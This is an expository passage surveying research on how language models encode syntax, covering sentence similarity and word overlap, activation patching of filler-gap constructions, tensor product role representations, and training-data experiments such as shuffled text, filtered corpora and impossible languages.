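Rizwan and colleagues found that shared words also influence sentence vectors in newer models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. One of their triplets consists of "a child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that uses the same words as the original but exchanges the two objects, "a child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake".

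Failures on such triplets were most common around the middle of the network. Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the word at each position, and these probes were least accurate at about the same depth. Sentences with shared words can therefore have similar vectors even where the words are hard to recover. Base and instruction-tuned versions performed almost identically in the first half of the network, but the instruction-tuned versions improved faster in the second half.

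Shared words also affect tools built on these vectors. BERTScore rates a summary by comparing its hidden states with those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues wrote distractors with misleadingly similar wording, and BERTScore rated them at least as high as the real summary in 64 percent of cases.

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) asked what different models' representations have in common. They compared 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B. For each model, they measured the distances between the vectors of many sentences. They then measured the agreement between two models as the correlation between their distances, which is high when sentences that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

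The researchers then altered the sentences for one model of each pair. They used 750 sentence pairs, mostly from HANS and PAWS, in which one model received a sentence such as "the president advised the doctor" and the other received "the doctor advised the president". The models' agreement barely changed at any depth, which suggests that it depends little on event roles. In a separate set of sentences, scrambling all the words reduced the correlation from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.44, so the agreement does depend on more than the list of words.

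Changing the logic of a sentence reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. But these changes often altered words as well, as in "nobody is riding the bicycle" and "a person is riding the bicycle". Wu and Khosla note that the effect grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the different words were not its only cause.

Role swaps may have a small effect because most of the distances are between sentences on different topics. Swapping the president and the doctor in a sentence barely changes its distance from one about a bicycle, so every model could encode the roles without the correlation changing much.

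### How roles can be readable without changing similarity

A specific proposal for how a vector might hold roles comes from Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. In a tensor product representation, each word's vector combines with a vector for its role, and the sentence is the sum of the results:

sentence = chef ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + linguist ⊗ object.

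The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. For example, ignoring the verb, suppose chef = (2, 1), linguist = (1, 2), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The chef as subject contributes (2, 1, 0, 0) and the linguist as object contributes (0, 0, 1, 2), so the sentence vector is (2, 1, 1, 2). With the roles swapped, it is (1, 2, 2, 1). The first two numbers always give the subject exactly. Yet the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors is 8/10 = 0.8, the same as that of "chef" and "linguist". When word vectors have equal lengths, swapping two similar participants produces a similar sentence vector, and including the same verb in both sentences makes their vectors even more similar.

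Zhang and McCoy tested the proposal on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations as subjects and objects. They fitted the formula to the hidden state of the final period in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. It accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in each model, and linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Denning and colleagues had found little role information at the same position in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The newer models may encode more, but the task was also easier, because it involved identifying the participants in one sentence instead of comparing two sentences. All the sentences were active and had the same form, so a probe could identify the subject by finding the first occupation. Tests with passive sentences would be needed to show that the code follows roles rather than word order.

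When models process two sentences together, they can also use information that the cosine similarity of separate representations does not capture. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) used pairs from PAWS in which the two sentences shared as many words in non-paraphrases as in paraphrases. Deng scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random paraphrase pair above a random non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the cosine similarity of separately processed sentences scored between 0.53 and 0.61. When the model read both sentences in one input, a linear probe on the last token scored about 0.90 to 0.96. The probe's score fell to about chance when Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one.

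A linear probe given the two vectors separately also stayed near chance, which Deng takes as evidence that neither vector carries the sentence's identity in an accessible form. But this probe adds a score for one sentence to a score for the other, so it cannot check whether their contents match. More flexible networks did better. A small transformer, trained on about 49,000 pairs to compare the frozen hidden states of all the tokens, scored between 0.68 and 0.70 for four models and 0.87 for Qwen2.5 14B. The separate hidden states therefore contain some of the information needed to recognise a paraphrase. PAWS includes changes other than role swaps, so these scores do not measure roles alone.

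Further training can make the vectors reflect such differences more strongly, but it can also make them worse at measuring sentence similarity in general. After Deng trained three small embedding models on PAWS, cosine similarity scored between 0.87 and 0.93. But on a general test of sentence similarity, the correlation between the models' scores and human ratings fell from nearly 0.9 to about 0.6.

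## Changing a model's internal states to see what it uses

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (3, 1), and the second is 1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one. Suppose too that the model scores the verb "is" as

2 × first number + 0 × second number.

A probe can read the subject's number perfectly from this state, but changing the 1 to −1 leaves the score at 6. If the second weight were 4 instead of 0, the same change would lower the score from 10 to 2. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, so only changing the state shows whether the score depends on the subject's number.

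### One experiment, step by step

The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one sentence to another. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, from April 2026, Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka use pairs such as these:

- The man knows who the teacher liked
- The man knows that the teacher liked

The first sentence could end there because "who" already stands for the person the teacher liked, but the second still needs an object, such as "her". Linguists call "who" the filler, the empty place after "liked" the gap, and the relation between them a filler-gap dependency.

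The experimenter first runs the model on the "who" sentence and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the "that" sentence and records the probabilities of the next word. In a third run, again on the "that" sentence, the experimenter replaces the hidden state of one word at one layer with the saved state from the "who" sentence. The remaining layers then continue as usual. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

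| Run | Probability of a period | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
| "That" sentence, unchanged | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| "That" sentence, with the state of "liked" copied from the "who" sentence | 0.20 | 0.05 |

"Her" was 20 times as probable as a period before the change, and a period was 4 times as probable as "her" after it, so the odds shifted by a factor of 20 × 4 = 80. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this factor, here ln 80 ≈ 4.4, so a score of 0 means the copied state had no effect.

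How much copying a state reveals depends on the word and layer. Copying the state of "who" before the first layer is the same as changing the word, and copying the state of "liked" after the last layer copies the finished prediction. Both have a large effect but reveal little. Copying states at the layers in between shows where information about the filler reaches the verb.

An experimenter can also change a single component, such as an attention head. Ablation removes the component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many sentences. Amplification multiplies the output by a number greater than 1. If a head adds (2, −1) to a state, bringing the total to (5, 4), ablation with zeros changes the total to (3, 5) and amplification by 1.5 changes it to (6, 3.5).

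### Gaps in different constructions

Many English constructions contain a gap, and most linguistic theories treat them as related. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether a model also processes them similarly. It used seven constructions, including two kinds of embedded question. The table shows five of them, with the expected next word in brackets.

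| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) |
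| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) |

Instead of copying a whole hidden state, the researchers copied its position along one direction, using a method called distributed alignment search. If b is the state they want to change, s is the saved state and a is a direction of length 1, the new state is

b + (s·a − b·a)a.

For example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (1, 8). Then b·a = 2 and s·a = 7, so the new state is (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). It matches s along a and is unchanged from b at right angles to a. Training finds the direction that best shifts the prediction from one kind of sentence to the other, without changing the language model.

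The researchers trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh and on two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The other used verbs with and without objects, such as "liked" and "ran", so the choice was again between "him" and a period.

In Pythia 1.4B, a base model from 2023, the directions had a significantly larger effect on gap constructions they weren't trained on than on either control, at every tested word from the filler to the verb. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. Five of the seven constructions can use "who", which might explain some of the transfer. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because transfer was weakest to embedded questions and relative clauses, which use the word.

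However, the effect depended on the words. The researchers made a second version of each construction in which the missing object is a thing, as in "I know what the man built". The table gives the predicted effects, in log odds, from their regression for Pythia 1.4B.

| Training and test sentences | Effect at the filler | Effect at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
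| Construction not in training, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction not in training, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, switching between people and things reduced the effect by about 4, while switching to an untrained construction reduced it by less than 1. Syntactic theory predicts the opposite, because "who" and "what" leave the same kind of gap. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in people, who repeat a sentence structure more readily when its words are also the same. A simpler explanation for some of the difference may be that changing the animacy usually also changed the verb and the competing next word, from "him" to "it". A direction trained partly to lower the probability of "him" would then do worse.

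Common constructions tended to transfer to others, and rare ones tended to benefit from transfer. In a sample of 16,622 sentences from the web, the researchers counted 308 embedded questions but only 6 pseudo-clefts, such as "who the man liked was the boy". One exception was relative clauses, which were the most common construction but transferred poorly. The researchers attribute this to their grammatical differences from the rest, but this explanation is hard to test with so few constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) still presents the results as evidence for a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

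Directions trained on single clauses also worked poorly in the middle of longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Their effect nearly disappeared after "said" and returned by the time the model reached "liked". The model must carry the filler across the clause boundary, but apparently in a different form from the one it uses within a single clause.

### The attention heads involved

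Similar hidden states could still come from different components, so Kumon and Yanaka patched attention heads one at a time, using the same seven constructions with a more varied vocabulary. In Pythia 1B, three heads near the middle of the network had large effects in all seven. The first few layers process the filler, these heads carry information about it to the verb, and later layers turn that into a prediction. A control task about capital cities, such as "Paris is the capital of France", gave a different pattern. The three heads also stood out in 20 embedded questions from real text. Larger Pythia models and two sizes of Gemma 3 had similar groups of heads shared across constructions.

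The researchers found no such common mechanism for "any" and "ever". They tested eight contexts that allow these words, including negation, questions and conditionals, and the most important components varied across them. They suggest the difference is because these words depend on meaning as well as syntax. A model can therefore do well on tests of a grammatical rule without having a single mechanism for it.

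Amplifying the three heads improved or maintained Pythia 1B's accuracy on nearly all the filler-gap tests in BLiMP. It also helped with several other areas of grammar, including subject-verb agreement when another noun comes between the two. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the heads may track hierarchical relations in general. The gains show that the heads affect more kinds of sentences than those used to find them, but a head that simply carried more information from distant words might also improve many of these scores.

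They then tried amplification on HANS, where every hypothesis reuses the words of its premise. They scaled the heads that the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B uses for filler-gap dependencies.

| Factor applied to the heads | Accuracy on HANS (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6 |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3 |
| 1.2 | 53.5 |
| 1.5 | 54.9 |

The gain was small. The model's score rose by 2.6 percentage points, from 52.3 to 54.9 percent, where chance is 50 percent. The steady rise suggests that the heads have some influence on the answers, but the researchers ran each experiment once and did not amplify other heads for comparison. The overall score also can't show whether the model tracked syntax better or only became more reluctant to answer "entailed". The starting score of 52.3 percent may be more informative than the gain, because the model could hardly do a task that depends on syntax even though it had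 heads for tracking one kind of syntactic relation.

### Rules about structure and rules about position

Another way to test whether a model uses hierarchical structure is to compare how it handles hierarchical rules and rules that only count words. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) adapted a 2003 experiment with human learners. The hierarchical grammars were those of ordinary English, Italian and Japanese. The linear grammars used the same words but followed rules that no human language has, such as putting "doesn't" in the fifth position. A model saw ten labelled sentences and had to judge whether another sentence followed the same rule. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the six models in the study.

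| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, active | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a | 96 | 70 |
| Hierarchical, passive | a chapter is read by a woman | … by woman a | 96 | 89 |
| Hierarchical, embedded clause | Sheela thinks that the woman reads the chapter | … reads chapter the | 98 | 61 |
| Linear, negation | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't | 81 | 70 |
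| Linear, reversed order | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman | 61 | 59 |
| Linear, question word | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? | 62 | 55 |

To find the components behind these judgements, the researchers looked at individual numbers in the outputs of the attention and token-processing steps, which they call neurons. Patching every neuron would take too long, so they estimated each effect from the slope, which is how fast the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" changes with the neuron's value. If raising the value by 0.01 changes the difference by 0.03, the slope is 3. If the neuron's value is 0.5 for one sentence and 0.9 for its partner, the estimated effect of patching is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

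For each grammar, the researchers kept the 1 percent of neurons with the largest effects. In all three languages, pairs of hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these neurons than pairs of one hierarchical and one linear grammar. The hierarchical grammars also overlapped more with each other than the linear ones did, so their combined set of neurons was about half as large as the linear grammars' set.

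The researchers then ablated neurons by replacing their values with averages. Ablating the hierarchical set lowered accuracy on hierarchical grammars significantly more than ablating an equal number of linear or random neurons. But on linear grammars, ablating the linear set did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating the hierarchical set. This may be because the researchers halved the linear set to match the size of the hierarchical one, leaving many of its neurons active. The separation was clearest in Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 1.5B and largely absent in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 0.5B, so the results are too mixed to call the sets "disjoint."

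The neurons might respond to familiar English rather than to hierarchy, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues repeated the test with nonsense sentences such as "a wug ungos the snorfle". Many of the same neurons were identified for hierarchical grammars in English and in nonsense. Ablating the neurons for hierarchical English also lowered accuracy on hierarchical nonsense more than ablating the neurons for linear grammars or random neurons. The neurons are therefore not tied to the meanings of the content words.

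But these neurons may not be tied to hierarchy either. In every hierarchical grammar, the researchers made the incorrect sentence by swapping the last two words, so in English it always ends in "a" or "the". A model could judge all of these sentences, including "a wug ungos snorfle the", by checking the last word. In the reversed grammar, the correct sentence ends that way, which could help explain why judging the two kinds of grammar relied on different neurons. Sentences with an error in the middle would be a better test.

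### Words bound to roles

If a researcher can say exactly how a hidden state represents a sentence, it should be possible to edit one part of the sentence and predict what the model will do. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested such a description. Two of them, R. Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen, had also built HANS. They use the tensor product formula that Zhang and McCoy apply to short sentences, in a more general form:

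hidden state = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Each f is the vector of a word, and each r is the vector of its role. The researchers call the words "fillers", a term that here covers any word in any position, with or without a gap. W is a matrix that mixes the resulting numbers, and b is a vector that is the same for every sentence.

For a small example, let doctor = (2, 1), lawyer = (1, 2), nurse = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "the doctor helped the lawyer" gives (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 2) = (2, 1, 1, 2). Let b be zero, and let W turn any four numbers (p, q, r, s) into (p + r, p − r, q + s, q − s). The hidden state is then (3, 1, 3, −1), in which no single number stands for the doctor or the lawyer.

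To replace the lawyer with the nurse, an experimenter subtracts W(lawyer ⊗ object) = (1, −1, 2, −2) and adds W(nurse ⊗ object) = (3, −3, 1, −1). The result, (5, −1, 2, 0), is what the formula gives for "the doctor helped the nurse". Every number has changed, but the doctor is still the subject. In the real test, the experimenter starts with the model's own hidden state and uses the formula only to calculate the change. If the formula describes the state well, the model should respond as if it had read the new sentence.

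McCoy and colleagues edited the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from 2025, while it worked on arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90 percent of the time. Some edits replaced a word, and others moved it to a different role, such as making "polite" describe the subject instead of the object in "the economists stopped the polite tourists". When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, such edits succeeded 98 percent of the time for adjectives, 89 percent for prepositional phrases and 96 percent for relative clauses. When a relative clause moved from a singular noun to a plural one, the model also had to change the clause's verb to agree with the new noun.

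Editing a word's own hidden states in GPT-OSS was nearly enough to replace that word. This worked much less well for moving a word to another role, which also required editing the states of later words. Information about structure therefore seems to be more spread out in GPT-OSS than information about which words are present.

Whether these roles are syntactic or only record word order varied between experiments. In seven models, including GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, the researchers fitted the formula to the internal state at the period ending sentences with varied syntax. Roles that counted a word's position from both ends of the sentence fitted much better than roles from its syntactic tree. But when the researchers edited GPT-OSS's internal states during the grammar tasks, edits based on the sentence's structure worked well, unlike those based only on word order. A model may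 store a sentence at the period mainly as a sequence, but use its structure when it has to transform the sentence.

The grammar tasks used nouns such as "spy" and "poet", and either person could help the other, so the model could not have used word meanings to tell who helped whom. The edits are therefore good evidence that it used syntactic structure. But the model was following instructions to manipulate grammar, and none of the sentences had a structure that implied something implausible, as "the bone chewed the dog" does.

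### Finding structure that is not there

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions that involve training can learn a property themselves instead of finding it in the model, a weakness of probes that interventions are supposed to avoid. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map. A more flexible version would pass the hidden state through a second neural network, change one number there and convert the result back. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, this more flexible kind of map can make any network appear to carry out any algorithm for its task.

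Different inputs almost always produce different hidden states, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the sentence from its state, look up the answer that the algorithm would give after the change, and return a state that makes the model produce that answer. The experimenter then attributes to the model a computation that the map performed.

Their experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They tested an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible map, interventions on untrained Pythia models with random weights had the predicted effect 100 percent of the time. The algorithm could also seem to fit the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model that can do the task.

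Restricting the method to linear maps is therefore a useful control, but it could miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They also note that their proof relies on extreme overfitting and does not guarantee success on new inputs, so testing on new data is another control.

Boguraev and colleagues limited their method to one direction and tested it on constructions outside its training data, which rules out most of these artifacts. But their sentences came from a few templates with a small vocabulary. When Kumon and Yanaka trained directions in the same way on Pythia 1B and tested them on new words and a new template, the effects changed a lot, while ordinary patching gave consistent results. The exact amounts of transfer in the 2025 study are therefore uncertain. The main finding is more certain,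 because patching also showed a shared mechanism and involves no training that could create one.

McCoy and colleagues used several controls to test the role formula. A version that gave every word the same role fitted poorly whenever order mattered, and some versions with many more adjustable numbers did worse than smaller ones. The researchers also fitted the formula without showing it certain words in certain roles, such as "scientist" as a subject, then tested it on those combinations. If a network stored each pairing of word and role as a separate item, the formula could do no better than guess the order of three unseen pairings, which would be right one time in six. It did much better than that in nearly every model and task. When the researchers built networks that did store each pairing separately, the formula failed, as expected. The formula also had an advantage over distributed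 alignment search, because the researchers fitted it to the hidden states and not to the success of the edits.

Ordinary patching is limited in a different way because it replaces everything in a state at once. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives an example from sentences that mention one person's name twice. Partway through training, a model wrongly preferred the repeated name as the next word. Replacing its hidden state at the second mention with one from a sentence that had a new name there reversed the preference. The state clearly mattered, but the patch changed both which name the state represented and whether that name was a repetition, so the experiment could not show which of them had caused the error. Similarly, patching "who" into a sentence with "that" copies the word along with any record of a gap. Patching between several constructions with different fillers helps separate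 the two, as would patching between "who" and "what".

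## Experiments that alter the training data

Language models learn from so much text that nobody can say which part produced a particular ability. A model that prefers "are" to "is" after "the keys to the cabinet" may have generalised from simpler sentences, or it may have seen thousands of sentences just like it. Researchers can find out by changing the training text, training a new model on it and comparing that model with one trained on the original. If the ability disappears, it depended on the information that the change removed. Each comparison requires at least one extra training run, so most of the models in these experiments are small.

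### Training on shuffled text

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters on books and Wikipedia. For one version, they shuffled every sentence so that no word kept its position. This model could still learn which words occur together in a sentence. For another, they drew words at random from the whole collection, which removed that information too. They then trained each model further on ordinary, unshuffled examples of each benchmark task, except for the agreement test at the bottom of the table, on which they tested the models without further training.

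| Test (accuracy, %) | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 |
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Agreement across an intervening noun | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |

Shuffling lowered scores on the benchmark tasks by an average of 3.3 points, while training on random words lowered them by 18. Sinha and colleagues concluded that word co-occurrence explains most of what this kind of pretraining contributes to benchmark scores. On agreement, though, the model trained on shuffled text did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

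The two results are compatible, because a model can learn something about word order from the task examples. To test this, the researchers shuffled those examples as well. Accuracy hardly changed on two tasks, which apparently require little information about word order, but it fell noticeably on the others, including PAWS.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in probes. A flexible probe recovered 87 percent of syntactic links from the normal model's hidden states, 79 percent from the shuffled model's and 80 percent from the random-word model's. The random-word text contained almost no syntax to learn, so most of that score must have come from word identities and the probe's own training.

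In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled text still contained traces of the original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. Short sentences also keep some neighbouring pairs by accident. If every word of "dogs chase cats" has to move, the only possible results are "chase cats dogs" and "cats dogs chase", and each preserves one original pair. Even shuffling the pieces left a weak trace, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

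They also tested the models on tasks that depend more on word order. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who explained the theory to work out who "he" is.

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
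| Filling a gap in a news summary (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 |
| Pronouns (Winograd schemas) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| Pronouns, filtered to remove easy cues (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 |

Scores fell by an average of 8.1 points on the tasks that seemed to need word order and 1.75 points on the two that did not. On the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model did no better than the random-word model, so information about which words occur together gave no measurable advantage.

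Ravishankar and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. A classifier given the hidden states of two words in a normal sentence identified which came first 72 percent of the time for the shuffled model, compared with 80 percent for the normal model and 50 percent for a model without position information. This may only show that the shuffled model's hidden states encode the positions of its input words, which they could do even if the model had learned nothing about English word order.

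Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because they study a masked-word model that was trained separately for each task, while most current systems predict text in order and answer from a prompt.

### Learning verbs from their sentences

A learner can use syntax to work out what words mean, although shuffling experiments treat syntax and word meaning as rival sources of information. The psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed in 1990 that children learn verbs this way, a process called syntactic bootstrapping. A parent who says "let's see if Granny's home" may be reaching for the phone, so watching the scene does not reveal what "see" means. The clause "if Granny's home" is a better clue, because verbs about thinking and finding out are often followed by clauses.

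In a 1999 experiment, adults watched silent videos of mothers with their children and guessed which word the mothers were using. They identified 45 percent of the nouns but only 15 percent of the verbs. With syntactic frames instead of the videos, they identified 51.7 percent of the verbs.

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, ran a comparable test on language models. They trained a small RoBERTa and the smallest GPT-2 on about 10 million tokens of speech to children, in three versions:

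| Version | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | you can eat your supper when it's cooked | nothing |
| Replaced words | you can eat your one when it's built | the words that usually accompany "eat" |
| Shuffled | can when cooked eat it's your you supper | word order |

All the models were tested on normal sentences. RoBERTa had to fill in a missing verb, and GPT-2 had to give "if you don't want a new mother you better be good" a higher probability than the same sentence with a verb such as "push" in place of "want". Both changes to the training data lowered accuracy, and shuffling lowered it more. Shuffling also affected mental verbs such as "want" and "think" more than physical ones such as "push" and "eat". GPT-2's accuracy dropped 9 points for mental verbs and 5 for physical ones.

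The result could mean that shuffling does more damage to a text than replacing words, or that models trained on scrambled sentences perform poorly on normal ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with nouns, replacing the verbs and other content words around each noun. For nouns, replacing words hurt more than shuffling in both models, a reversal that a general weakness of the shuffled models would not produce.

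However, shuffling also destroys short word sequences such as "want to" and "think that", which a model could use without representing clauses or subjects. Children use the number of noun phrases in a sentence as a clue to a verb's meaning, so a syntactic account predicts that keeping noun phrases whole during shuffling should have helped the models learn verbs, but it did not. The experiment therefore shows that these models learn verbs largely from word order, but not how abstract the useful patterns are. It still complicates the contrast between lexical cues and syntax, because a model's knowledge of what "want" means may come partly from the positions in which the word appears.

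### Sentences a model has never seen

Filtered-corpus training, which Abhinav Patil and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes a single construction from the training data, whereas shuffling removes all word order. An experimenter might delete every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, train a model on the rest, and then test whether it prefers "are" to "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". The model can't be repeating a pattern it saw in training, so a correct choice has to come from indirect evidence in other kinds of sentences. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that filtering had little effect on the grammaticality judgements of either type of model tested.

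*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) applied the method to phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" precedes a plural noun. Models trained on a modest amount of text learned this rare pattern even when the text contained no examples of it. They learned it less well when the researchers also removed related constructions, such as "a few days".

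Misra and Mahowald had to guess in advance which constructions would help. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for helpful training sentences without such a guess. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preference for grammatical sentences would change if one training sentence counted for more or less. The calculation compares the parameter change that would strengthen this preference with the one that the training sentence produces.

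Suppose a model has only two parameters, and moving them in the direction (2, 1) would strengthen the preference most. Sentence A moves them by (3, 0) and sentence B by (1, 1). Multiplying each move's numbers by the matching numbers in (2, 1) and adding the results gives 6 for A and 3 for B. A scores higher only because it moves the parameters further. Dividing each score by the length of the move gives 6/3 = 2 for A and 3/√2 ≈ 2.1 for B, so B ranks slightly higher. The actual method also corrects for how the parameters interact.

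Dai and colleagues trained five transformers with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, they set aside the direct examples and identified the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the text. They then trained new models without those 60,000 sentences. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences most influential for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

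To check whether the influential sentences mattered only because they shared words with the test pairs, the researchers instead removed 60,000 sentences chosen for their shared vocabulary. Accuracy fell less than when they removed the influential sentences. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did, but they were 4.7 times as likely (the median across phenomena) to meet some of the structural conditions that define the phenomenon. This is some of the clearest evidence that models generalise from one sentence to another by structural similarity and not just by shared words.

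Two details weaken this finding a little. For passives and three other phenomena, the filter removed only examples that used BLiMP's own vocabulary, so the "indirect" evidence about passives could include passives with other words. The largest drops also tended to occur where the original models were already weak. They passed 55 percent of the pairs on one of these phenomena and only 31 percent on another, which is worse than guessing.

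### Two rules that fit the same examples

Training text can also be consistent with more than one rule. Linguists often illustrate this with English yes/no questions, in which an auxiliary verb such as "is" or "can" moves to the front. A learner could infer a linear rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
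|---|---|---|
| The boy is hungry | Is the boy hungry? | Is the boy hungry? |
| The boy who can swim is hungry | Can the boy who swim is hungry? | Is the boy who can swim hungry? |

If every question in the training text resembles the one in the first row, both rules fit the data perfectly. The experimenter trains a model on such questions and tests it on statements like the one in the second row. Its answers show which rule it favours when the training data fit both.

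A network's architecture, depth and length of training all affect whether it learns a hierarchical or a linear rule. In 2020, McCoy, Frank and Linzen compared many recurrent networks and found that only those with built-in tree structure consistently preferred hierarchical rules across tasks. Shikhar Murty and colleagues reported in 2023 that ordinary transformers could switch to the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training examples. Networks of medium depth did this better than very shallow or very deep ones. In the same year, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a transformer on speech to children, and both behaved more as if they had learned the linear rule than the hierarchical one.

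The training objective also matters. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers learned the hierarchical rule when trained to predict whole sequences. This is probably because a model trained to predict only the question can succeed with any rule that picks the right auxiliary. Predicting the statement as well is easier if the model identifies which noun each verb agrees with, and in a sentence with a relative clause, that depends on hierarchical structure. Transformers therefore have no fixed preference for either rule.

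Training on other hierarchical material could in principle create such a preference. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-1B for 500 steps on artificial strings that encode phrases, agreement and movement but contain no words, and then for 25,000 steps on ordinary web text. In one run, the model needed only 15,755 steps of web text to match the final performance of a model trained only on web text. Including the initial 500, that is 16,255 steps, about 35 percent fewer than 25,000. The average reduction was 29 percent.

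But early training on the strings did not improve the model's grammar. It passed 75.5 percent of BLiMP's pairs, compared with 75.8 percent without the strings. A simpler artificial language of interleaved brackets also saved 29 percent. Early exposure to hierarchy thus helped the model learn faster, but these results do not show that it led the model to choose different rules.

### Languages no human would speak

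Chomsky, like Bolhuis and his co-authors, has claimed that models learn impossible languages just as well as real ones. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on systematically altered English. Futrell and Mahowald cite the study as evidence against the claim. The examples below come from the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, "books", "he" and "lf".

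| Language | Example |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Every second token, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Verb ending replaced by a marker four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

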